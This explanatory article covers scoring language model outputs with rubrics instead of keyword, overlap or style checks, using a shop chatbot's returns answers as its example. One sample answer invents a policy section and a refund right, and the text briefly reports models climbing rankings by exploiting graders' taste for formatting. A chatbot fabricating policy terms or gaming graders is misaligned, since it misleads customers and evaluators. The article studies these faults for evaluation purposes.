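# Scoring language model outputs with multi-dimensional rubrics instead of keyword or style checks

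## What is a scoring rubric, and what did it replace?

A scoring rubric is a written set of criteria, often with points attached, for judging a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays and oral presentations. Since about 2023, researchers and AI companies have also used them to judge the output of language models, which are AI systems that write text in reply to a request. They also use them to judge the work of agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps. A criterion is a single requirement in the rubric, such as "the answer gives the correct deadline". Several criteria may belong to one dimension, which is an aspect of quality such as accuracy, completeness or clarity. The person or model that applies the rubric is the grader.

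Work with one correct form needs no rubric. A program can mark a multiple-choice test against an answer key. Most of what people ask of a language model, such as an explanation, a summary, a letter or advice, has no single correct form. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, calls an answer "open-text" when no answer key can list every acceptable version. A law student's opinion on a case is open-text, and so is a chatbot's reply to a customer.

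Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to write such a key for translation. Their annotators took 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words, and typed in the English equivalents they could think of for each phrase. For "prime minister", an annotator might also enter "premier", "PM" and "head of government". Software then combined the phrases into whole sentences. With all the annotators' work combined, the median sentence had more than 20 billion English versions. Some were clumsy or ungrammatical, so that figure overstates the number of good translations. Even so, the collections missed translations that other people had produced independently. Turning one of those into the nearest listed version would mean changing about 19% of the words for Arabic and 34% for Chinese, often for differences as small as "that" instead of "this". Listing every acceptable answer to a question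 would be harder still, because there is no source sentence to fix the meaning and the writer also chooses what to mention.

A wrong text can also look right, because language models write fluent, confident prose whether or not the content is true. A made-up section number, for example, looks just like a real one. Both problems appear in a hypothetical case where a shop's chatbot must answer a customer from the shop's returns policy.

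| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Policy | "Unopened goods may be returned within 30 days. Faulty goods are repaired or replaced free for 12 months; a refund is given if the repair fails." |
| Question | "My laptop broke after 40 days. Can I get my money back?" |
| Answer A | "Not yet. The shop must mend or swap it at no cost, and you get your money back if the mend fails." |
| Answer B | "Great question! Under the 12-month warranty you can choose a full refund or a free repair. Section 4.2 pays refunds within 14 days." |
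| Answer C | "You can have it repaired free." |

Answer A is right. The 30-day rule covers unopened goods, so it doesn't apply to the broken laptop, and 40 days is well within the 12 months for faulty goods. This assumes the laptop failed by itself. The customer gets a free repair or replacement now, and a refund only if the repair fails. Answer A says this using "mend" for "repair", "swap" for "replace" and "at no cost" for "free".

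Most of Answer B is made up. The policy doesn't offer a choice between refund and repair, and it has no Section 4.2 or 14-day payment term. Only the 12 months and the free repair are based on its text.

Answer C is true but incomplete. The customer asked about money, and C leaves out the possible replacement and the refund after a failed repair. Someone who read only C could conclude that a refund was impossible.

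### From matching words to marking criteria

Early automatic scorers compared strings of text. A keyword check passes an output if it contains certain words, such as "refund" and "12 months". An overlap metric counts what the output shares with a reference answer that somebody has accepted as correct. *ROUGE* (2004), a package for scoring machine-written summaries, counts the word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with human-written ones. BLEU is a similar metric for translation. These metrics take almost no computation and always give the same output the same score.

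Dreyer and Marcu argued that BLEU and similar metrics computed distances well and failed only because they had too few correct translations to compare with. A distance score separated human from machine translations better than BLEU did when it used the enormous sets of correct translations in their study. But building a large enough set took two or three annotators and between 4 and 7.5 hours of work per sentence, so nobody can do it for a chatbot's daily output.

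The next step was to replace the comparison with a judgement, where a grader reads the output and gives it one overall mark, or picks the better of two outputs. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used language models as the graders, arguing that overlap metrics were ineffective for open-ended questions. They wrote 80 questions with follow-ups, collected people's votes on which of two chatbots had answered better, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to make the same choice. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

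The same paper showed that a plausible wrong answer could easily mislead the model. In 20 trials on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct 14 times. Zheng and colleagues also show a problem that GPT-4 misgraded even though it could solve it when asked separately. Supplying a reference solution cut the failures to 3 in 20. They also found that graders of that generation tended to favour longer answers and whichever answer came first.

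Those figures describe models that have long been superseded. Single marks have an older problem that does not depend on the model. Six out of ten could mean a false answer in good prose or a true answer that stops too soon. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that an overall score offers little insight into why a model succeeded or failed.

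Schools had met the problem decades earlier, with human graders. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, asked 53 readers to grade 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-point scale. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. Ninety-four percent of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and no paper received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was .31, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The researchers had deliberately left the grading uncontrolled, so the readers shared no standard. Trained examiners would presumably agree more closely.

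Some of the disagreement was systematic, though. Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds marks that rise and fall together, sorted the readers into five "schools of thought". Haswell's *Paul B. Diederich?* (2014) lists the qualities behind them as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor. Two readers could grade the same essay differently because one cared about its argument and the other about its spelling.

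Diederich's remedy was the third step, separate marks on stated criteria. His 1966 scale had eight criteria, each worth up to five points, which the grader weighted and added up. According to Haswell, Diederich wanted the scale to replace the "blur" of general impressions with a "common vocabulary" that teachers could use to settle their differences. Researchers used the scale for more than two decades. Critics, including Haswell, later accused the 1961 study of reducing writing to a few standard traits. Their criticism applies to any rubric, because a quality that no criterion covers earns no points, however much a reader would have valued it.

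### Where the word comes from, and what it now covers

The word "rubric" is much older than the scoring practice it now names. James Popham, an emeritus professor of education at UCLA, traced its history in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics*, a 1997 article for ASCD, an association of educators. Monks who copied sacred books began each major section with a large red letter, and "rubric", from the Latin *ruber* (red), came to mean a section heading. About two decades before Popham's article, specialists who scored student compositions borrowed the word for their scoring rules. Popham writes that "scoring guide" would have worked as well, but suggests wryly that it wasn't opaque enough.

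Popham gives a rubric three parts: criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a strategy for turning judgements into a score. Many education specialists still require the descriptions. They don't count a checklist of yes-or-no items or a rating scale from "poor" to "excellent" as a rubric, because neither describes what work at each level looks like.

Writers on language models use the word "rubric" more loosely. Chen and colleagues, who take the concept from educational measurement and cite Brookhart, define a rubric by four properties: its criteria are stated in plain language, explicitly organised, divided into independent units, and worded so that different graders can check each one and reach the same result. A list of yes-or-no questions qualifies under this definition, and such lists have become common. The best-known example is probably HealthBench, a 2025 test of health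 conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria. Nagl finds that legal tests of AI also long relied on closed questions or on keyword and overlap scores, but that the leading ones have adopted expert rubrics since 2025.

### Kinds of rubric

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the judgement. In holistic scoring, the grader weighs everything together and records one mark. In analytic scoring, the grader marks each criterion or dimension separately and may add the marks up afterwards. For the returns question, an analytic grader would record one mark for accuracy, another for completeness and a third for clarity. An atomic criterion is the finest division, a single yes-or-no question such as "Does the answer make the refund depend on a failed repair?" Chen and colleagues describe this as judging "whether" rather than "how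 much". They treat holistic scoring more as a forerunner of the rubric than as a full rubric.

Some criteria need more than a yes or no. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, also allows ordered levels, such as clarity from 1 to 4, and unordered categories. Rao and Callison-Burch object to the common view that a rubric is just a prompt, text given to a model along with the answer. Whoever writes a rubric must also decide each criterion's scale and weight, how to combine the marks, and what the grader should do when the answer gives too little information to decide.

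They give three reasons for marking each criterion separately. First, separate marks reduce the halo effect, the tendency of an overall impression to influence the judgement of each part. In the returns example, a grader who likes B's friendly tone might mark its facts too generously. Second, researchers can measure how far graders agree on each criterion and find the ones that cause trouble. Third, developers can see what to repair, because "leaves out the refund condition" is more useful than a low number.

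*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that analytic rubrics, which mark each criterion separately, did not consistently bring scores closer to human judgement than holistic ones. In one comparison, GPT-4o's agreement with human judgement was 0.536 under a holistic rubric and 0.167 under an analytic one. The study attributes this partly to the rule for combining the separate marks, under which a disagreement on any single criterion could upset the comparison of two texts. The division into criteria and the method of combining the marks therefore need separate scrutiny.

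Rubrics also differ in how many tasks they cover. A general rubric covers a whole type of task. For customer replies, one criterion might be "every statement is supported by the shop's policy". An instance-specific rubric covers only one question, so it can name specific facts, such as "the answer mentions a free repair or replacement". Popham criticized both extremes. He argued that criteria tied to one task gave teachers nothing to teach, because they described that task and not the underlying skill, and that very general criteria amounted to saying that good answers are good.

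Popham's first objection, to task-specific criteria, is much weaker outside the classroom. He conceded that such criteria make scoring faster and agreement between scorers more likely, but told teachers to put instructional value first where the two conflicted. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot has answered correctly will usually put fast, consistent scoring first. His objection to vague criteria applies equally to chatbots, since "the answer is helpful" leaves each grader to decide what "helpful" means.

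Finally, a rubric can score the finished output or the steps that led to it. Chen and colleagues recommend scoring the steps to catch correct results that a model reached by faulty reasoning. For an agent that has booked a journey or changed a program, the steps may matter as much as the result.

### Author, grader and user of the score

Using a rubric involves three roles, which different people or machines can fill. The author writes the criteria, the grader applies them, and the user of the score acts on the result. In the shop, the manager who knows the returns policy might write the criteria, a model might grade thousands of replies against them, and the head of customer service might use the scores to decide whether the chatbot goes live. In other settings, a researcher uses the scores to compare models, or a developer uses them to train one.

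Nagl argues for keeping the jobs distinct because each can go wrong separately. The manager might leave the replacement option out of the rubric, so an answer would get no credit for offering it. The grader might misread "mend" and mark answer A down. In law exams, where a grade can decide a career, Nagl wants the model only to propose marks, while the examiner sets the standard and makes the final decision. This would let a candidate contest the criteria, how they were applied, or the final decision.

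Scores can also mislead the user even when they rank outputs perfectly. As Nagl points out, a grader that gives every exam script three points too many still ranks the scripts correctly. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which script is best, but candidates who should have failed will pass.

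## What goes wrong when keywords, word overlap or style decide the score?

Suppose the shop tests its chatbot with a program that gives an answer one point for each of the strings "refund", "repair" and "12" that it contains. All three appear in the policy's 18-word sentence on faulty goods. The last column of the table shows a simple overlap score, the number of words in that sentence that also appear in the answer.

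| Answer | "refund" | "repair" | "12" | Keyword score | Policy words shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | no | no | no | 0 of 3 | 4 of 18 |
| B, mostly made up | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 | 7 of 18 |
| C, true but incomplete | no | yes, inside "repaired" | no | 1 of 3 | 2 of 18 |

The false answer ranks first on both scores, and the keyword check puts the best answer last. Word overlap places A above C only because A contains "or", "if", "the" and "fails". A reply that pasted in the whole policy would share all 18 words but leave the customer to work out which rule applied.

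### Synonyms, negation and parts of words

If the shop added "mend", "swap" and "money back" to its list, A would score. But B would keep its three points, because no list of topic words can detect the false promise in "choose". Negation causes the same problem. "You can't get a refund or a repair after 12 days" contains all three strings but contradicts the policy.

C gets its point only because the program matches parts of words and so finds "repair" inside "repaired". Matching whole words would drop C's score to zero, but matching parts of words also wrongly finds "12" in "120 days".

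In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) describe these faults in their own keyword score. They studied whether a language model that refuses dangerous requests still refuses them after retraining on harmful examples. They measured how harmful its answers were using a list of 31 words, including "weapon", "hack", "poison", "address" and "harm". Each listed word in an answer added ten points, up to 100.

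According to their appendix, the program searched inside words, so "harm" matched "harmless" and "drug" matched "drugstore". It also ignored negation. A refusal to "address" a request because the information would be "harmful and illegal" scores 30, while a detailed dangerous answer that avoids the listed words scores 0.

This distorted the study's results. Before the harmful retraining, all three versions of the model refused all ten test requests. Afterwards they refused two, three and five of them. Yet the average harm score fell from 24 to 20 for one version and from 27 to 19 for another, and stayed at 26 for the third. Akram and colleagues explain that the scores fell because the lost refusals had contained listed words. They acknowledge that ten requests and one run per version are too few to rank the three defences, but the example shows how a keyword score can improve while a model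 gets worse. They relied mainly on OpenAI's moderation service, which rates content for safety, rather than on the keyword score.

Researchers have also used lists of phrases to detect refusals. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) counted a reply as a refusal if it began with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or a variation, and cited eight earlier papers as precedent. This worked tolerably while models refused in stock sentences, but a reply can apologise and then comply, or refuse in words that aren't on the list. Akram and colleagues' list included "illegal", so an answer that called a scheme illegal and then explained how to carry it out would count as a refusal.

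Researchers therefore began to add a second check. Wang and colleagues also used a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, to decide whether replies to harmful requests had really complied. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined its phrase list with human evaluation. Phrase lists now matter mainly for reading older results.

### Correct answers in an unexpected form

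The best measurements of how often string checks reject good answers come from mathematics, where answers are usually objectively right or wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of the programs and models that check answers when companies train language models. When a rule-based maths checker accepts an answer, the answer is correct at least 99% of the time. But these checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and only 35% to 58% on general-science questions. One audit in the review re-examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these had failed because of language, formatting or notation.

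The differences can be tiny. *TinyV* (2025) lists cases in which the model wrote "f(x)=2x" where the reference answer was "f(x) = 2 x", or left out an optional plus sign before the infinity symbol. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of four configurations of widely used maths checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. Two laboratories using different configurations could therefore publish quite different scores for the same answers.

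The problem gets worse outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model had judged correct. A rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of them, and a language model trained for checking accepted 78.7%. The rule-based checker did worst on lists and free text, and it could fail even on multiple-choice questions when a model wrote out the option instead of giving its letter. This comparison assumes Gemini's verdicts were correct. It also covers only answers that Gemini had accepted, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers each checker would accept.

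### Overlap with a reference answer

*Legal Case Document Summarization* (Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) found that experts' scores for legal summaries correlated with ROUGE at .13 to .21 and with BERTScore at .07. BERTScore compares words by how a neural network represents their meaning, so it should give synonyms more credit than ROUGE does. Nagl cites these figures in his review of legal grading.

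But these correlations rest on very little data. Three law experts rated 35 summaries, one from each of seven methods for each of five Indian court cases. For each method, the researchers correlated the five expert scores with the five metric scores, then averaged the seven results. A single case can greatly change a correlation over five points. The experts' ratings also correlated with each other at only .525. The study therefore supports the view that these metrics track expert judgement poorly, but the exact values are unreliable.

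The ranking of methods is perhaps more informative, because one version of ROUGE reversed the experts' order. The experts gave an average of 3.9 out of 5 to DSDR, which selects sentences from the judgment itself, and 2.8 to BART-MCS, which writes its own summary. On the larger test set of 100 cases, that version of ROUGE gave BART-MCS .330 and DSDR .270. The experts had complained that the machine-written summaries were less organised and often contained incomplete sentences. A summary can have these faults and still share many words with the reference.

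Nagl cites a similar result from a test of case-law analyses, where the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations. A made-up citation changes only a few words in a long analysis, so it has little effect on the score. He also points out that overlap metrics penalise a defensible alternative argument for using different words and reward copying the reference.

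Replacing a word-overlap metric with a language model doesn't automatically help. Nagl's review includes a study of Swiss headnotes, the short summaries that precede published court decisions. A model grader that compared each headnote with a reference on generic categories correlated with expert ratings at .26, the same as ROUGE.

### Essays written for the scoring program

Schools and testing companies met these problems before language models existed. Automated essay scorers relied on what *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* calls "numerical proxies", countable features that stand in for good writing. One such scorer, e-rater, favoured long essays, many long paragraphs and rare words, according to a commentary published by the National Education Policy Center. Educational Testing Service, the company behind e-rater, used it to score essays in the Graduate Record Exam, a US test for postgraduate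 admission.

Such proxies can work reasonably well on ordinary essays, since students who write more and know more words often write better. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* mentions a 2012 University of Akron study that found little difference between human and machine grades over large batches of essays. The proxies become less reliable when writers try to score well on them directly.

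Les Perelman, who had retired from MIT, showed in 2014 that automated essay scorers can give high scores to nonsense. His program, the BABEL Generator, strings long words into grammatical but meaningless sentences in under two seconds. Engadget (2014) quotes a typical one: "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." Business Insider reports that one of its essays earned 5.4 out of 6 from MY Access!, a writing tutor that shared its scoring technology with the Graduate Management Admission Test. In Perelman's account, *BABEL Generator*, the nonsense scored consistently high on every platform he and his collaborators tried, including e-rater.

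ETS researchers responded by trying to detect the nonsense. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) asked whether a program could recognise BABEL essays without flagging the work of honest students. They later obtained a patent, *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2023), for a classifier trained on both kinds of essay. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* argues that this solved a problem that didn't exist. The generator was a research tool built to show that students could put the same proxies into any paper, however incoherent.

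The objection seems right, because a detector for one program's output doesn't remove the proxies from the scoring. Students could still raise their score by padding an essay with long words by hand.

### Length, formatting and confidence

A modern language model would probably recognise the sentence about privateness as nonsense. Fluent answers are harder to judge, because human and model graders both respond to how an answer looks.

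Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes from a chat service whose users chose between two replies without knowing which model had written them. A reply won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than its rival, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also preferred richer formatting and replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may have taken the wait as a sign of deeper thought. Nagl cites studies in which professional graders' grades also rose with length, legible handwriting and, in law essays, legal jargon.

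Some of this preference may be deserved, because a longer answer often contains more. To separate form from content, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five model graders on pairs of answers that varied the form and held the content fixed. Some pairs gave the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold type. Others set an answer against a version about 2.8 times as long that was no better. An unbiased grader would call every pair a tie. The table shows the share of pairs in which the grader chose the formatted or longer version, minus the share in which it chose the plain or shorter one.

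| Grader | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting had a large effect on four of the five graders. Length had mixed effects, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter text. When the shorter version was incomplete, all five graders chose the complete one in at least 88% of cases. The order of the two answers hardly mattered, unlike in the 2023 tests by Zheng and colleagues.

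Formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to compare 30 of the Markdown pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human comparison was small, and newer models have since replaced these graders, so anyone who uses a current model as a grader would have to repeat the test.

A confident tone can also raise scores. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored answers to job-interview questions. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610. Every model scored the hedged answers lower. An interviewer might reasonably value confidence, so this isn't a clean test of whether tone can hide an error.

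*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a stricter test. It has a language model rewrite pairs of answers so that the wrong one gains assertive phrasing, invented citations or professional formatting, while the right one stays plain or becomes hesitant. Answer B in the returns example has two of these features, since it states its errors assertively and cites a section number.

Other studies suggest that style can affect ratings more than accuracy does. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) reports that model graders' preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following. According to *From Lists to Emojis*, language models can climb popular rankings by exploiting graders'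 preference for lists, links, bold text and emojis.

### How style corrections work

The best-known correction comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it after users had asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method. The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength β and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. The correction adds a term for style:

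P(chatbot 1 wins) = σ(β₁ − β₂ + γz)

Here z is the difference in style between the two replies, γ is the weight voters give to it, and σ turns any number into a probability. A program finds the β and γ that best fit all the votes. If long replies tend to win whichever chatbot wrote them, γ accounts for that advantage, so the chatbots' estimated strengths, β, don't include it.

For length, z starts as the difference between the two replies' token counts, divided by their sum. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between short replies. It gives 20/60, or about 0.33, for replies of 40 and 20 tokens, but 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for replies of 520 and 500 tokens. The full correction has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists, but Li and colleagues found that length mattered most.

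The rankings changed noticeably, with GPT-4o-mini falling below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rising. In Scale AI's ranking, correcting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth, and correcting for Markdown moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, since o3 often replied without formatting. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) publishes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents.

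Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. A reply that sets out its reasoning is longer and may also be better, in which case the correction removes credit it had earned. Arena gives the same warning about its later correction for sentiment, because a positive tone may also go with better answers. These corrections also adjust the average standing of whole models over many votes, so a shop with one reply to check can't use them to show that answer B is false.

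For individual answers, the more promising remedy is to score accuracy and style separately. *Style Over Substance* found that this significantly improved the judgements of model graders, particularly on factual accuracy. It did not significantly improve the judgements of crowd workers, the people paid online to rate the answers, evidently because they didn't check the facts.

Soumik prompted the grader to reason step by step and score five criteria, and ran the prompt twice with the answers in opposite orders. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. But people also like long, well-formatted replies, so closer agreement with their votes doesn't prove that style had less influence.

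### When a code check is the right tool

Code is still useful for some grading because it takes little compute, gives repeatable results and applies exact rules as written. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones. The language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

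Code checks suit word limits, required fields, file formats and short answers with only one accepted form. For example, IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, tested whether models followed instructions that a program could verify, such as writing a minimum number of words or including a keyword. A keyword check was appropriate there because the instruction was to include the word.

Problems start when people test an easily checked task in place of a harder one. Nagl notes that closed formats such as multiple choice measure a different skill from open-text answers. In one study he cites, help from GPT-4 raised law students' results by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but did not improve their results on essays.

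As a working rule, a code check is enough when it passes exactly the replies that meet the requirement. To test this, a rubric writer can try to write one answer that meets the requirement but fails the check, and another that passes the check without meeting the requirement. For "the reply has at most 60 words", a word count is enough because neither answer can be written. For "the reply explains the refund rule", a search for "refund" is not enough, because answer A explains the rule without using the word and answer B uses the word without explaining the rule.

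Even a perfect check tests only the requirement it was written for. A nonsensical response can meet a word limit, and a program can pass its tests and still be unusable.

A rubric can therefore use code to check one criterion and a person or a model to judge the others. In the shop's rubric, code might check the word limit, and a grader might judge whether the reply makes the refund depend on a failed repair.

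Code can also point the grader to suspicious details, such as numbers in a reply that appear in neither the policy nor the customer's question. This check would flag "4.2" and "14" in answer B and nothing in A or C. The shop shouldn't fail a reply on this basis alone, because a correct reply might say that the customer has more than 10 months of cover left. A reply with no new numbers can also be false, such as "Under the 12-month warranty you can choose a full refund."

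Another option is to trust the code when it accepts an answer and have a model recheck every answer it rejects. Whether this helps depends on the model. With 1,000 maths answers, half of them correct, and the error rates from the MATH-500 comparison, the code accepts 448 correct answers and no wrong ones. If the model makes errors at the same rates on the remaining answers, it recovers about 44 of the 52 correct answers that the code rejected, but it also accepts 168 wrong ones.

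## Which dimensions should be scored, and who should write the criteria?

A grader needs a written criterion to judge whether a reply explains the refund rule. Someone has to choose and word these criteria, and several experiments suggest that bad ones can be worse than none. The shop's returns question is a small enough example to show the whole procedure.

### A rubric for the returns question

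Which dimensions to score depends on what the score is for. The manager wants to know whether the chatbot can go live, and a false promise could cost the shop money, so her rubric must catch false promises even in replies that are otherwise good. If she were choosing between two chatbots that never made false promises, she could focus on how clearly they explain things.

The next step is to list the ways a reply could succeed or fail. Chen and colleagues distinguish criteria based on the task, on how models have behaved before, and on outside knowledge, and all three are worth searching. The customer asked about money, so the reply has to deal with the refund. Earlier replies may show that the chatbot tends to invent section numbers. The policy supplies the facts about repair and replacement. Some requirements are unstated. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example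 of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request mentions neither. Similarly, the laptop's owner needs plain language even though they didn't ask for it.

A list like this soon gets too long. One way to shorten it is the content validity ratio, which Lawshe proposed in 1975 and which Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, apply to rubrics for AI. Each of N experts says whether a criterion is essential. If n of them say yes, the ratio is

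(n − N/2) / (N/2)

A criterion scores 1 if everyone agrees that it is essential, 0 if exactly half do, and below 0 if fewer than half do. If four of five staff members call the refund condition essential, it scores 0.6. If only one thinks the reply must thank the customer, that criterion scores −0.6 and the manager can drop it.

The remaining qualities can then be grouped into dimensions. Two qualities belong to different dimensions if a reply can be good on one and bad on the other. Answer B is easy to read but mostly made up, so clarity and accuracy are separate. Answer C is accurate but leaves things out, so accuracy and completeness are separate too. "Politeness" and "friendliness" would almost always rise and fall together, so scoring both would mostly count the same quality twice.

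The grader should be able to judge each criterion from the evidence at hand, which here is the policy, the question and the reply. "The customer will be satisfied" fails because the grader can't see the customer's reaction, and "The reply is legally correct" fails because judging it would require knowledge of consumer law. A criterion also shouldn't reward a reply for omitting something the customer needs to know. Answer C says nothing about refunds, so it would earn the points for "does not promise an immediate refund" but not for "tells the customer that no refund is due yet".

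The manager must also choose between yes-or-no questions and rating scales. Researchers at Google compared the two in *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (2025), using answers about conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. They replaced broad ratings with a larger number of narrow yes-or-no questions. Many of these don't apply to a given answer, so their "adaptive" rubric kept only the relevant ones. Both expert and non-expert graders agreed with each other more closely than when they used rating scales, and grading took about half as long.

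Nagl also finds that yes-or-no verdicts produce better agreement, but warns that this is partly because coarse labels discard information. Two graders who would have given an answer 3 and 4 out of 5 may both say yes. He also wants graders to record "not met", "not applicable" and "uncertain" separately, because a bare "no" could mean any of them.

For the returns question, a yes-or-no score is enough for the facts. Clarity is a matter of degree, so the manager describes three levels. A reply gets 2 points if the customer can tell from one reading what the shop will do, 1 if they have to reread it or look up a term, and 0 if they still can't tell.

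Finally, the rubric needs a negative criterion, which takes away points for a fault. Without one, the chatbot could give answer A, add an invented Section 4.2, and still get full marks. The complete rubric looks like this.

| Dimension | Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Tells the customer that no refund is due yet | 3 | yes | no | no |
| Completeness | Offers a free repair or replacement | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
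| Completeness | Says that a refund follows if the repair fails | 2 | yes | no | no |
| Clarity | Is easy to follow (0 to 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy | States a right or clause absent from the policy | −5 | no | yes | no |

The points add up to 10 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C, which exactly reverses the ranking from the keyword check.

The rubric counts one mistake twice. A reply that promises an immediate refund loses the 3 points for the first criterion and another 5 for stating a right that the policy doesn't give. The manager may want this, since she fears false promises most, but she should choose it knowingly.

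### Testing and revising the draft

Three answers are too few to test a rubric. The manager should also write some replies herself, including good ones with unusual wording, bad ones, and ones designed to fool the grader. For example, she could take a perfect reply and add "Repairs take no more than five days." The policy has no such term, so the score should fall from 10 to 5. If the grader misses the addition, the last criterion needs rewording.

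*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test. A language model writes deliberately bad answers that the current rubric might let through. A second model call, given only the task and one of these answers, lists the answer's defects, and any defect the rubric doesn't cover becomes a new criterion. In another check, a model writes an answer that meets every criterion, and a reviewer looks for anything important it leaves out.

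To measure the effect, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight models with their generated rubrics and with rubrics by human experts. Adding the criteria found using bad answers raised the average correlation between the two rankings from 0.362 to 0.388. This gain was small, but it was the largest from any single step in the first round of revision. Checking the draft against the task's explicit requirements had produced no gain.

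Comparing answers from a strong and a weak model can also expose poor criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues subtract the weak model's pass rate on each criterion from the strong model's. If 90% of the strong model's answers and 40% of the weak model's meet a criterion, the difference is 0.5. A difference near zero means the criterion doesn't separate the two models, and a clearly negative one suggests it rewards the wrong quality. This assumes that the strong model writes better answers. A near-zero difference doesn't justify dropping a safety requirement that both models meet.

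The author should settle the rubric before grading starts. If graders find a fault later, Nagl recommends creating a new version, noting what changed, and regrading every earlier answer on the changed criteria. Otherwise two equally good answers could get different scores because one was graded before the change and the other after it. The shop would also need a new version whenever its returns policy changed.

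### Eight common faults

RIFT (Rubric Failure Taxonomy) names the ways a rubric can fail. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) lists the eight faults in RIFT's original version. Four concern a single criterion, and four concern the rubric as a whole. The examples here illustrate them with the returns question.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A vague term with nothing to anchor it | "The reply is helpful" |
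| Non-atomic | Several separate requirements in one criterion | "The reply is correct, complete and polite" |
| Ungrounded | A fact to check, without the means to check it | "The reply matches the policy", when the grader has no copy |
| Misaligned or rigid | The wrong aim, or a needlessly narrow demand | "The reply uses the word 'warranty'" |
| Missing criteria | No criterion for something the task requires | Nothing about the refund after a failed repair |
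| Hackable | An easy way to score well without a better answer | One point for each policy term in the reply |
| Low signal | Similar scores for good and bad answers | Criteria only for spelling and greeting |
| Redundant | Two criteria for the same requirement | "Repair is free" and "The customer pays nothing for repair" |

The version by Aich and colleagues lists nine faults. It separates "misaligned" from "rigid", drops "low signal", and adds badly set weights. They report that 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts gave more points to less essential criteria. But their "expert panel" consisted of five characters simulated by a language model, so the result shows only that the model's assessment of which criteria mattered differed from the human experts' assessment.

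Dixit and Hosseini used language models to look for the eight faults in HealthBench Professional, a medical test with criteria written by physicians. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified 65.4% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid and 29.6% as non-atomic. Counting only faults found by a majority of five models lowered the figures to 55.9% and 11.3%. The models also differed in which criteria they classified as faulty. Their average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

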